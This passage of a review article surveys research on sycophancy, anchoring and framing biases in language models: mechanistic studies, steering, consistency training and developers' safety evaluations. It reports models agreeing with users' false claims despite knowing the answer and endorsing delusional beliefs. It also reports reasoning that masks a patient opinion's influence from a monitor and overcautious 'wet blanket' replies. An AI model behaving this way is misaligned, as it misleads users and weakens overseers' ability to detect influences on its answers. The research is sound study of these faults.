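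### "I believe" and "they believe"

Claims of expertise made almost no difference in the same experiment. The sycophancy rate changed by at most 4.4 percent in any model, whether users introduced themselves as novices or as leading experts. Grammatical person mattered more, as first-person opinions produced 13.6 percent more sycophancy on average than the same opinions attributed to somebody else ("they believe").

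Wang and colleagues found that Llama's average activations for beginners, intermediates and experts pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.997, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The similarity between first-person and third-person experts was −0.04. First-person prompts also moved the activations further from those of the plain prompt than third-person prompts did, starting at about layer 24. The researchers conclude that models ignore expertise because they don't represent it.

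This conclusion goes too far, because the comparison again used layer 32. A model could encode a user's expertise in an earlier layer without using it, and little trace might remain by layer 32. For the same reason, the larger shift for "I believe" may only reflect the change in behaviour. First-person prompts change the answer more often, so the activations just before the answer should differ more too. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have learned from human text to treat "I" as a direct, subjective appeal, but they didn't test this.

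Indifference to expertise may also be limited to small or older models. The much newer models that Shapira and colleagues tested did respond to how credible a source was.

### From the opinion to the answer

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used a better control to separate the user's opinion from the model's answer. For example, the correct option might be (D) Helium while the user believes it is (B) Hydrogen. The control prompt contains no opinion but swaps the two labels, so Helium becomes (B) and a model that knows the answer writes "B". Both prompts change the model's answer from D to B, one because of the user's opinion and the other because the correct label has changed.

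They used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under every swap but incorrectly after being given a false opinion. In Llama, at least one of the three possible wrong opinions changed the answer on 32.8 percent of the questions it had answered correctly under every swap.

They then patched activations from the plain prompt into each of the other two, one layer at a time, at the final token. In Llama, patching the label-swapped prompt began to restore the original answer only after layer 16, so the model selects its answer there. Patching the prompt that contained the opinion had an effect from about layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the final token several layers before the model selects an answer, in a form that the logit lens can't detect.

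Chen and colleagues applied the same method to single attention heads and found two groups. Late heads mattered for both prompts, and probably retrieve whichever answer the model is going to give. A few earlier heads, which they call opinion heads, mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. Patching the four strongest in Llama cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100 percent to 13.5 percent, on questions selected because the model had answered them sycophantically. The effect was spread across more heads in the other two models, where patching ten heads left the share at 18.6 percent in Mistral and 23.0 percent in Gemma.

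Patching requires a copy of the prompt without the opinion, which a developer won't have in ordinary use, so Chen and colleagues also tried switching heads off. Switching off a single head in Llama raised accuracy on the prompts with an opinion by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the plain prompts by at most 6.

The opinion heads do more than copy an option's letter. Largely the same heads mattered when the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element without naming it, and when the questions had no options. Chen and colleagues also moved the output of single heads from one question into an unrelated one. Moving a late head's output carried over the first question's wrong answer, while moving an opinion head's output had only about a fifth of that effect. An opinion head seems to carry a pointer to whatever the user prefers, which the late heads then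 follow.

The model retains its knowledge, since restoring four heads usually brings the correct answer back. But during the sycophantic run, the user's opinion redirects the search before the model retrieves that answer. Probes support this account, since they detected the user's answer in the opinion heads but little trace of the correct one, and the late heads carried the user's answer too. The probes covered only selected heads at the final token, so another part of the model could still hold the correct answer.

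Most of this mechanism exists before post-training. Seven of the ten strongest early heads in the post-trained Llama model were also among the ten strongest in its base model, but their average effect rose from 0.051 to 0.116 with post-training (an effect of 1 would mean that a single head fully restores the original answer). The late heads barely changed. This is consistent with post-training strengthening an existing tendency, although the comparison can't show which stage of post-training is responsible.

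### When the user only asks "Are you sure?"

When a user doubted an answer without suggesting another, only four of Llama's ten most important early attention heads were the same as when the user proposed a specific wrong answer. Some of the others strongly encoded the original, correct answer just as the model was about to give a new one. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress the correct answer.

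If so, the model holds the correct answer while giving a wrong one. But it had already written the correct answer in its first reply, so the heads may carry whatever that reply said, correct or not. An experiment in which the first reply was wrong could distinguish the two explanations.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, tried to prevent this kind of reversal in two smaller models. They trained probes to distinguish conversations where the model changed its answer from ones where it kept it, then steered the model away from the direction each probe had learned. The table shows how many initially correct answers became wrong after the user's challenge.

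| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLPs, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Combined activations after a layer, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering along a random direction produces a third of the apparent improvement in Llama. The probe direction still reduces reversals by about 18 points more than the random one in Llama and 11 points more in Gemma. This is better evidence than *CogBias* offered for its directions. On two other sets of questions, steering the heads reduced reversals in Llama by only 5.1 and 6.7 points, compared with 26.7 in the table. In Gemma the reductions were 7.6 and 0.9 points, compared with 6.3.

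High probe accuracy didn't reliably predict where steering would work. In Gemma, a probe on the combined activations reached 99.6 percent accuracy, yet steering those activations didn't reduce reversals. The probes may have picked up on wording, because sycophantic replies in the training examples opened with phrases like "You are absolutely correct to question me". Successful steering could leave this politeness in place. In one example, the steered model apologized to the user, then repeated its correct answer.

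### Tracking the opinion or tracking the truth?

Pandey's *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) favours the more worrying view, that models recognize the user's error and agree regardless. According to Chen and colleagues, the paper identifies attention heads involved in both sycophancy and lying. They object that Pandey found these heads by contrasting correct opinions with incorrect ones, so the heads probably track truth.

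The objection depends on what differs between the prompts. Suppose half the users correctly say "Helium" and half wrongly say "Hydrogen". Every prompt contains an opinion, so a head that passes on the user's choice does so in both groups, and its average activity over many questions differs little between them. The activity of a head that responds to whether a claim is true will differ consistently, so the search will find that head even if it has nothing to do with the user.

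| Prompts compared | What differs | What the heads found this way may track |
|---|---|---|
| Correct opinion and wrong opinion | Whether the user's claim is true | Truth |
| No opinion and wrong opinion | Whether there is an opinion, and the model's answer | The opinion or the answer |
| Original labels and swapped labels | The letter of the correct answer | The answer |

The second comparison would also be ambiguous on its own. Sycophantic answers and lies are both false, so heads that track truth could be active in both even if a sycophantic model isn't deceiving anyone. Chen and colleagues therefore combined this comparison with the third.

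Genadi and colleagues found some evidence that Gemma represents truthfulness and sycophancy separately. Steering the model along a direction that earlier work had linked to truthfulness made its answers more accurate, but it gave in to challenges just as often. The similarity between that direction and the sycophancy direction averaged −0.22 across attention heads. We would expect some negative similarity, because the model's final answer is false when it gives in and true when it keeps its original answer. But if the sycophancy direction only measured falsehood, the figure should be much closer to −1.

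### Is sycophancy one thing?

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) compares three behaviours. Sycophantic agreement means repeating a user's false claim even though the model can answer correctly, genuine agreement means repeating a user's true claim, and sycophantic praise means flattering the user. If a user says that 18 − 12 = 5, the reply "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5" contains both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

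They computed a direction for each behaviour from differences in average activations, as *CogBias* did. In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout.

They then steered three models along each direction. The table gives the average change in the targeted behaviour in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviours in brackets.

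| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

Praise and agreement are clearly separate in the model, so a developer who suppresses one may leave the other unchanged. The difference between sycophantic and genuine agreement is harder to explain, because by definition they differ only in whether the user's claim is true. The direction for sycophantic agreement can't represent only falsehood, because steering towards falsehood should also make the model reject users' true claims, and steering along this direction rarely did. But whether the claim is true may still be a large part of what the direction represents.

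This experiment also bears on whether models know they are wrong. In the middle layers of Qwen3 30B, the activations distinguished sycophantic from genuine agreement almost perfectly. However, the unsteered model almost never agreed with these simple false claims, so the researchers must have supplied most of the sycophantic replies themselves. The result therefore shows that the model can detect an error in a finished reply, not that it knew the right answer while producing a wrong one. That could still help an overseer flag false agreement after the fact.

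The separation was less clear in longer conversations, where the user kept pressing a false belief. Steering Qwen3 30B towards sycophantic agreement made it give in 0.26 turns earlier on a five-turn scale, while steering it towards genuine agreement made it give in 0.02 turns earlier. But both kinds of steering had similar effects on how often the model changed its position, adding 0.14 and 0.10 changes respectively.

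Sycophancy about facts may also differ from sycophancy about opinions. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied models that stopped correcting a false claim and models that gave up a neutral position to endorse the user's view. They trained a probe on one kind of sycophancy and tested it on the other, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

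| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The steering directions for the two kinds had a similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama, so whether they are the same thing depends on the model.

Baez and colleagues also report that steering Llama with two separate directions reduced sycophancy more than steering with one combined direction. With two directions, sycophancy fell to 9 percent for facts and 7 percent for opinions, compared with 11 and 14 percent with one. Part of this gain may come from having two steering strengths to adjust, which gives more settings to choose the best result from.

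*Gotta Catch them all* divides sycophancy by apparent motive into warmth, approval-seeking and conflict avoidance. Its main evidence is that, from layer 14 of Gemma 2 9B onwards, probes identified with perfect accuracy which of these modes a prompt had asked for. But these probes, like those in *CogBias*, may have detected the instruction in the prompt. Without such instructions, probes still identified the mode in 96.7 percent of cases, but the situations also differed between modes, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have picked up regularities in the text. The taxonomy also fits poorly with an earlier, preliminary comparison in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025). That study, which used other models, found little or no relation between the sycophancy direction and emotionality, the trait that includes anxiety, whereas the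 newer paper defines conflict avoidance partly by anxiety.

The more credible finding in *Gotta Catch them all* is that the modes shared one dominant direction and most of the attention heads that mattered, and differed only in smaller ways. Vennemeyer and colleagues, by contrast, found nearly unrelated directions.

The two papers divide sycophancy differently, so both could be right. One separates agreement from praise, which are different outputs, while the other separates warm agreement from anxious agreement, which are the same output in different tones. The choice of model may matter too. Both findings of a largely shared direction come from Gemma models, while both studies that included Llama found separate directions in it. Testing all these divisions on the same models would show which explanation is right.

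### Screening training data

Developers could use these directions before training as well as after it. According to Vennemeyer and colleagues, the 2025 paper *Persona vectors* automated the extraction of such directions in order to monitor and adjust sycophancy at scale. (A persona vector is a direction that represents a character trait.) In principle, the same direction could show whether a dataset would make a model more sycophantic. For each prompt $x_i$, a developer would compare the activations $h$ for the dataset's answer $y_i$ with those for the model's own answer $\hat{y}_i$, and measure the difference along the sycophancy direction $v$:

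$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, \hat{y}_i)\right] \cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

A clearly positive $d$ would mean that the dataset's answers lie further in the sycophantic direction than the model's own, so training on them might move the model that way. Measuring $d$ could catch problems that fact-checking misses, such as the warmly worded training answers that made models more sycophantic.

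The screen would work only for the kind of sycophancy that $v$ represents. Suppose a dataset teaches a model to endorse users' opinions, and the dataset's answers differ from the model's own by one unit along the direction for opinion sycophancy. Given the similarities that Baez and colleagues measured, a screen that used the direction for factual sycophancy would register 0.84 in Gemma but −0.11 in Llama. The negative value would make the dataset look slightly less sycophantic than Llama's own answers.

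## Do longer reasoning, instructions or retraining remove the biases?

Longer reasoning, instructions and retraining have each reduced some biases in language models, but none removes them reliably. Longer reasoning seems to help mainly with questions whose answers can be worked out. Instructions have worked better against sycophancy than against anchoring. Retraining has greatly reduced some biases, but it may also teach a model to ignore users who are right.

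### Does thinking longer help?

Psychologists often attribute anchoring and framing effects to fast, associative thinking, which slow, deliberate reasoning can correct. In the disease problem, for example, someone who stops to subtract 200 from 600 will notice that the two descriptions match. If a chain of thought does for a model what deliberation does for a person, a model should become less biased as it reasons more.

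In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan tested this prediction on seven models from four developers, using 30 vignettes that covered six biases. He compared each reasoning model with a counterpart that answered directly. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, this was the same model with its reasoning switched off. Reasoning can't be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 or the reasoning version of Qwen3, so their counterparts were sibling models with different parameters. He asked the reasoning models to use at most 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens of reasoning, and made 12,350 calls in total.

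The models didn't use the amounts he requested. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens per call.

| Model | Limit of 0 | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within the token limits but rarely needed that many tokens. For GPT-5.1, the service relaying the requests converted each limit into an effort setting, and all three limits above zero led to the same amount of reasoning. Nothing enforced the limits for the other two models, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79 percent of calls. Kraishan therefore analysed how many tokens each model used.

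On average, the reasoning models scored 0.031 higher than their counterparts on absolute bias, which ignores the direction of a shift. This difference is not statistically significant (p = .157). If reasoning had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 16 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.010 to +0.074. Most of the average scores were between 0.24 and 0.30, so even the low end of that interval would be a small reduction, and reasoning is unlikely to have greatly reduced bias across these vignettes as a whole.

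But reasoning could have reduced one bias without changing that average much. If reasoning cut anchoring by a third, from 0.16 to 0.11, the average over six biases would fall by only 0.009. Qwen3, a reasoning model, showed the weakest anchoring (0.11), and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning showed the strongest (0.20). Separate tests for each bias found no reliable effect of reasoning, but each used only five vignettes.

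No model's absolute score fell reliably as it used more tokens, either. This test covers a narrower range than the table suggests, because Kraishan measured reasoning on a logarithmic scale:

$$d = \log_2(\text{tokens} + 1)$$

On this scale, Claude's increase from 0 to 437 tokens counts as 8.8 steps and its increase from 437 to 620 as half a step. For Claude and GPT-5.1, the test therefore mostly compares some reasoning with none. The other two models reasoned at length whatever the limit. The results don't show whether 10,000 tokens of reasoning would work better than 500.

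### What does a reversed bias mean?

Only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans. The p-values in the table below are adjusted for Kraishan's six tests. Escalation of commitment means sticking with a failing plan because one has already put so much into it, and confirmation bias means favouring evidence for what one already believes.

| Bias | Average score | p | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
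| Anchoring | +0.163 | .037 | Human direction in all seven models |
| Framing | −0.336 | .010 | Reversed in all seven |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | .197 | Reversed in all seven |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | .227 | Reversed in all seven |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | .256 | Reversed in all seven |
| Availability | −0.035 | .256 | Reversed in six |

A framing score of −0.336 still shows a bias, because it means the wording moved the average answer by about a third of the scale, in the opposite direction from people's. A model that ignored the wording would score 0. A tester who checked only whether models respond to framing as people do would miss this bias.

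Kraishan hypothesizes that preference training pushed the models past neutral. For loss aversion, he notes that choosing the option with the best average outcome would produce the same reversal. If that's right, the two versions of those vignettes differ in something that should affect the choice, and the score doesn't measure a bias.

The reversal may also come from the vignettes. All seven models answered the same five, so if those five are unusual, they could push every model the same way. Kraishan's argument that sampling alone would not produce the same reversal in all seven models doesn't rule this out. A simple check would be to give the five framing vignettes to GPT-4o, which shifted in the human direction on Malberg and colleagues' much larger set.

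Five vignettes are also too few to establish an effect unless it is very consistent across them. Even without correcting for multiple tests, an average over five must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero to be significant at the .05 level. Loss aversion had the largest average effect, but the effect varied so much between vignettes that its confidence interval includes zero (−0.914 to +0.031).

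### Why do other studies find that reasoning helps?

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* reports the least anchoring in reasoning models. Its dataset, SynAnchors, has 60 questions where the model first says whether the answer is higher or lower than the anchor, and 40 where an irrelevant number comes first. A question counts as anchored if the shift is both statistically significant and large. For an irrelevant number, "large" means that the answer changes by more than 20 percent on average. Here are the shares of anchored questions for five of the eleven models:

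| Model | Comparison with the anchor | Irrelevant number | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

This is weak evidence that reasoning itself reduces anchoring. DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o by about two questions in a hundred, and did slightly worse with irrelevant numbers. The study didn't compare either reasoning model with a version that answers directly. Both reasoning models are also very large, so they may resist anchors because they store more facts about the topics, such as fjords and pelicans.

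The researchers also found that DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought mentioned the anchor less often on questions with little anchoring. They take this as a sign that reasoning dilutes the anchor with other information. But the same pattern would appear if the model had already learned the answers to those questions, because it could then answer without discussing the anchor or being influenced by it.

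Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, found that reasoning models were less prone to anchoring when they negotiated a price. The model playing the seller was either given no special instructions or told to use anchoring, and in a third condition the buyer also learned of that instruction. To test reasoning, the researchers kept the same seller and changed only the buyer. This isolates the buyer's effect, although the buyers may have differed in more than their reasoning.

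However, a high opening offer can raise the final price without distorting anyone's estimate of what the item is worth. According to *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), models that played buyer and seller tended to propose a price near the midpoint of the last two offers. Suppose they followed this rule exactly:

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{p_t + p_{t-1}}{2}$$

The offers then approach $(p_1 + 2p_2)/3$, where $p_1$ is the seller's opening offer and $p_2$ the buyer's reply. If the buyer replies with $30, the offers approach $40 when the seller opens at $60 and $50 when the seller opens at $90. A reasoning model could look less anchored because it bargains harder than someone following this rule.

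*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) appears to contradict both studies because it reports that stronger models are consistently anchored. It used 62 questions from a prediction game. In one, the model must predict the temperature at a beer festival in Ottawa, given that it was 68°F at the same time the previous Sunday. The prompt also includes a hint, either Tom's prediction of 60°F or Sally's of 76°F. Across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, only 11 of 162 differences between answers given with the low and high hints went against the direction of the hints.

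But Tom and Sally's predictions are evidence, and so are last week's lowest and highest share prices, the hints in another question. A sensible forecaster would move somewhat towards them. Lou and Sun use "stronger" to mean GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and none of their three models was a reasoning model, so their results don't conflict with the claim that reasoning models do better.

Differences between the questions may explain much of the remaining disagreement. SynAnchors includes many factual questions, such as the number of fjords in Norway, and a model can get closer to the answer by recalling related facts or calculating. Kraishan's marketing budget question has no correct answer, so even a careful chain of thought may keep returning to the only number in the prompt. Jhang's results lend some support to this explanation. On problems that require Bayes' rule, asking models to spell out the arithmetic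 brought their errors close to the minimum. Researchers could test the explanation directly by switching one model's reasoning on and off for both kinds of question.

### Instructions against anchoring

A user can't retrain a commercial model but can easily change the prompt. The SynAnchors study tested several prompt changes on two small models. The table shows the share of all questions that still counted as anchored.

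| Change | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| "Think carefully" instruction | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Relevant background facts | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| A second attempt to improve the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| The model sets its own standards, then rethinks | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Reasoning reduced anchoring in both models when they had compared the answer with the anchor. The share of anchored questions fell from 38.3 to 19.0 percent in Llama and from 43.3 to 34.5 percent in Qwen. With irrelevant numbers, the share rose from 29.0 to 33.3 percent in Llama and from 35.0 to 50.0 percent in Qwen. The study recommends reasoning as a remedy, but these figures support it for only one kind of anchor.

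Lou and Sun likewise found that asking the model for a chain of thought, telling it to ignore the hint and asking it to reflect were not enough. They recommend giving it hints from many angles instead. The estimate should be reasonable if the prompt includes both Tom's and Sally's predictions, because the hints roughly balance, but the model is still just as sensitive to them. The user also has to know already which way the prompt is slanted.

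Kraishan asked models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five vignettes, but only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the effect. On a budget scale from 0 to 100 percent, that would reduce a shift of about 16 percentage points by 1.5. The result narrowly misses significance (p = .057). A simpler test that counts only the direction of each change couldn't have reached significance with five vignettes, because even five changes in the same direction have a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or .063, by chance.

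There's little basis for saying that restating the number reduces anchoring more than longer reasoning does. Kraishan contrasts the small improvement from restating it with longer reasoning, which he says didn't reduce anchoring at all, but neither effect was statistically significant and he didn't compare them directly.

### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve an estimate by guessing more than once and averaging their guesses, because some of the errors cancel. Jhang tested a version of this on language models. He asked for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right, and calculated the weighted average. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher drives a lorry for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. When asked for a single estimate, it gave 2 percent. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5 to 5 percent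 and had a weighted average of 1.925 percent.

The method did little to reduce bias. Of 45 tests that Jhang had planned in advance, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction, but only one of these effects exceeded the minimum size he had set for an effect to matter. That effect was an increase in error in the open model gpt-oss-120b.

Later experiments showed that asking the model for weights could make the results worse. Compared with asking for several estimates without weights, it increased the error on Bayes' rule problems by 2.75 percentage points and widened the gap between two framings of the same facts by 3.88 points. When Jhang took a plain average of the same estimates instead of using the weights, the results changed by less than 0.1 points, so the results got worse because the request changed the estimates the model wrote.

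A model writes its five estimates in a single answer, where each depends on the ones before it, whereas a person who guesses again a week later may have forgotten the first guess. If an anchor has moved all five estimates in the same direction, averaging them does not remove the shift.

### Instructions against sycophancy

Coirault (2026), in *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?*, reports that researchers reduced chatbots' habit of agreeing with users. But a drop in agreement doesn't by itself show that a method works, because a model that contradicted everybody would also agree less. Testers also need to measure separately how often the model disagrees when the user is right.

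Changing the form of the user's message may work better than telling the model how to behave. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared how models responded to questions and to statements of varying certainty. Models were much more sycophantic towards statements, especially confident or first-person ones. Asking a model to turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than asking it not to be sycophantic. For instance, "I'm convinced that Sydney is the capital of Australia" would become "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?"

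UK AISI found that a two-step version worked best, although models were even less sycophantic when users asked a question in the first place. Rewriting a statement as a question probably helps because it leaves out the user's conviction. That's harmless for a fact about Australia, but a nurse's conviction that a patient is getting worse is evidence, which the rewritten question could omit.

These instructions may also wear off in long conversations. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, had models talk to simulated users with delusional beliefs. When Luthra told the models to be honest partway through, they pushed back, but they affirmed the delusion again within a few turns of the user returning to the original line of conversation. The models could correctly criticise the same claims when shown them outside the conversation. Luthra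 suspects that models revert because of their own earlier agreement, but didn't test this. Most of the experiments used one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and some had small samples.

Instructions against a bias can also increase it, as they did on most of the judgment tests in *CogBias*. Users and developers therefore have to measure how each instruction affects each bias.

### Training for the same answer with and without the cue

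Hase and Potts trained models to report a cue's influence. Consistency training tries to remove the influence instead. In 2024, Chua and colleagues published a version called bias-augmented consistency training, which works like this:

1. The model answers a question without a cue, and the developer saves the whole response, including the chain of thought.
2. The developer adds a cue, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is B.
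3. Training makes the model more likely to give the saved response to the question with the cue.

If $x$ is the original question, $x^+$ is the question with the cue, and $y$ is the model's saved response to $x$, training minimizes

$$L = -\log P(y \mid x^+)$$

The loss $L$ is small when the model is likely to write the same response despite the cue. The method doesn't require the correct answer, so developers can also use it on questions without an answer key.

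Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now obsolete, on a single cue, a user's suggested answer. Biased reasoning in response to that cue fell by 86 percent on tasks that weren't part of the training. Other kinds of bias, which the training had not covered, fell by an average of 37 percent, so most of that bias remained. The second result matters more for safety because developers can't list every cue that might influence a model.

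In 2025, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the method to a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared it with a variant that trains the model's activations on the cued prompt to match those on the uncued one. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally. The original method, which trains on responses, worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to fulfil harmful requests.

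A similar but much smaller attempt had little effect on anchoring. The SynAnchors study trained its two small models on their own unbiased conversations. The share of anchored questions fell from 34.7 to 33.3 percent in Llama and from 40.0 to 37.0 percent in Qwen. The training conversations came from a dataset of only 100 questions, which may be too few.

Consistency training also preserves any faults in the saved response, so it can only help if the model behaves better without the cue. If a model's answer without the cue is that the Moon takes 40 days to orbit the Earth, it will learn to give the same answer with the cue. If it flatters everyone who shows it a poem, even those who give no opinion of it, it will learn to keep doing so. This may help explain why Africa and Mani found that consistency training increased sycophancy in models with deliberately induced faults, whereas Chua and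 colleagues found a large reduction.

Retraining could also teach a model to contradict users who are right. This can happen if the user's suggestion in the training data always differs from the saved answer, because the model could fit the data either by ignoring suggestions or by treating them all as wrong. Developers can prevent this by including suggestions that match the saved answer, and can check for it by testing the trained model on correct suggestions.

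A model that learns to ignore every suggestion will sometimes make mistakes as a result, because some suggestions are good evidence. The method therefore suits cues that are never evidence, such as a number on a slot machine, much better than it suits opinions. For opinions, the training target would have to depend on how reliable the source is, which can't be determined from the model's uncued answer.

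Framing bias is difficult to remove for a different reason, because every version of the disease problem has a frame. A developer could train the model to answer the "deaths" version as it answers the "lives saved" version, or the reverse. Either would make the answers consistent, but the developer would also be deciding whether the model chooses the sure option or the gamble.

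## What do the biases mean for safety evaluations?

Developers need to test a model for biases before they release it. Biases can also distort safety evaluations, because developers often use one language model to judge another and because a model's result can depend on how the tester worded the prompt.

### Sycophancy tests before release

In the summer of 2025, a few months after OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic reported that every model it tested from either company, except OpenAI's o3, was sycophantic to some degree. In the worst cases, a model advised a simulated user with delusional beliefs to seek help, then began to endorse those beliefs a few turns later. OpenAI's tests focused on other problems, such as jailbreaks and invented facts. The models tested are now obsolete, and the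 two companies have since mostly reported on their own models.

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests and results. In its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic lists sycophancy among the subjects of its alignment assessment. One of its tools is Petri, a program anyone can download, in which one model, the auditor, plays a user and tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. Another model reads the conversation and scores it for traits such as sycophancy. According to *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026), a set of notes on an Anthropic post, the three Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. That is a large improvement, but a relative figure doesn't show how much sycophancy is left.

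Another test checks whether a model tells users when their question rests on a false premise. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 did so 77.2 percent of the time and Claude Mythos 80 percent. Anthropic's expert testers nevertheless described Opus 4.7 as prone to sycophancy. The percentages don't show how often the models disputed premises that were true.

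Anthropic checks for both sycophancy and the opposite fault. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which discourage, dismiss or moralize too much, had become slightly more common. Reporting only the first result would have made the change look like a pure gain.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the company's flagship model, but its chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment include none labelled as a test for sycophancy, anchoring or framing. The closest are simulated conversations about mental health and emotional reliance, which measure how often the model's messages comply with OpenAI's policies. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, so it may well run them, but these chapters report no sycophancy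 score that outsiders could compare.

### A patient's opinion

The Astra card includes one test that resembles a sycophancy test, in the chapter on whether a second model can monitor Astra's reasoning. The test, "Health Queries: Patient Opinion", is a version of the planted-cue test. It makes a controlled change to a health question, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer.

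OpenAI doesn't say how far the opinion moved Astra's answers, but its reporting rules allow a rough inference. It omits any result where fewer than 10 percent of cases show a detectable effect, and it includes a test in the comparison only if both models had reportable results at most levels of reasoning effort. The opinion must therefore have detectably affected at least 10 percent of cases at most levels, in both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that influence could be reasonable, since patients know things about their own symptoms that a model doesn't.

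Astra's chain of thought tended to justify the answer with a reason that seemed independent of the patient's opinion, which made the opinion's influence harder to detect than in GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than its predecessor's did. A patient who reads only the answer may therefore learn more about this influence than a monitor that reads only the chain of thought. In Young's experiments on open models, by contrast, the chain of thought revealed more about what influenced the model than the answer did.

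### Models as judges

Developers use model judges because people can't read everything. To compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and a monitor classified each result by how badly the model misbehaved. Some critics think developers rely on model judges too much. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticizes the card as mostly "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision.

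*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo et al., 2023) introduced CoBBLEr, an early benchmark for biases in models used as judges. More than a dozen models, all now obsolete, judged pairs of answers written by themselves and each other. The benchmark tests whether a judge's preference depends on factors such as the answers' order, length or authorship, or a claim that most people prefer one of them. On average, about 40 percent of the comparisons showed signs of bias.

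Order bias is the easiest of these to measure. Suppose a judge compares models A and B's answers to 100 questions twice, with the order reversed the second time. It picks the same answer both times for 70 questions, 42 from A and 28 from B. For the other 30, it picks whichever answer comes first.

| How the tester counts | Share of questions won by A |
|---|---|
| A always comes first | 72% |
| A always comes second | 42% |
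| Both orders, with a changed verdict counted as a tie | 57% |
| Both orders, with changed verdicts left out | 60% |

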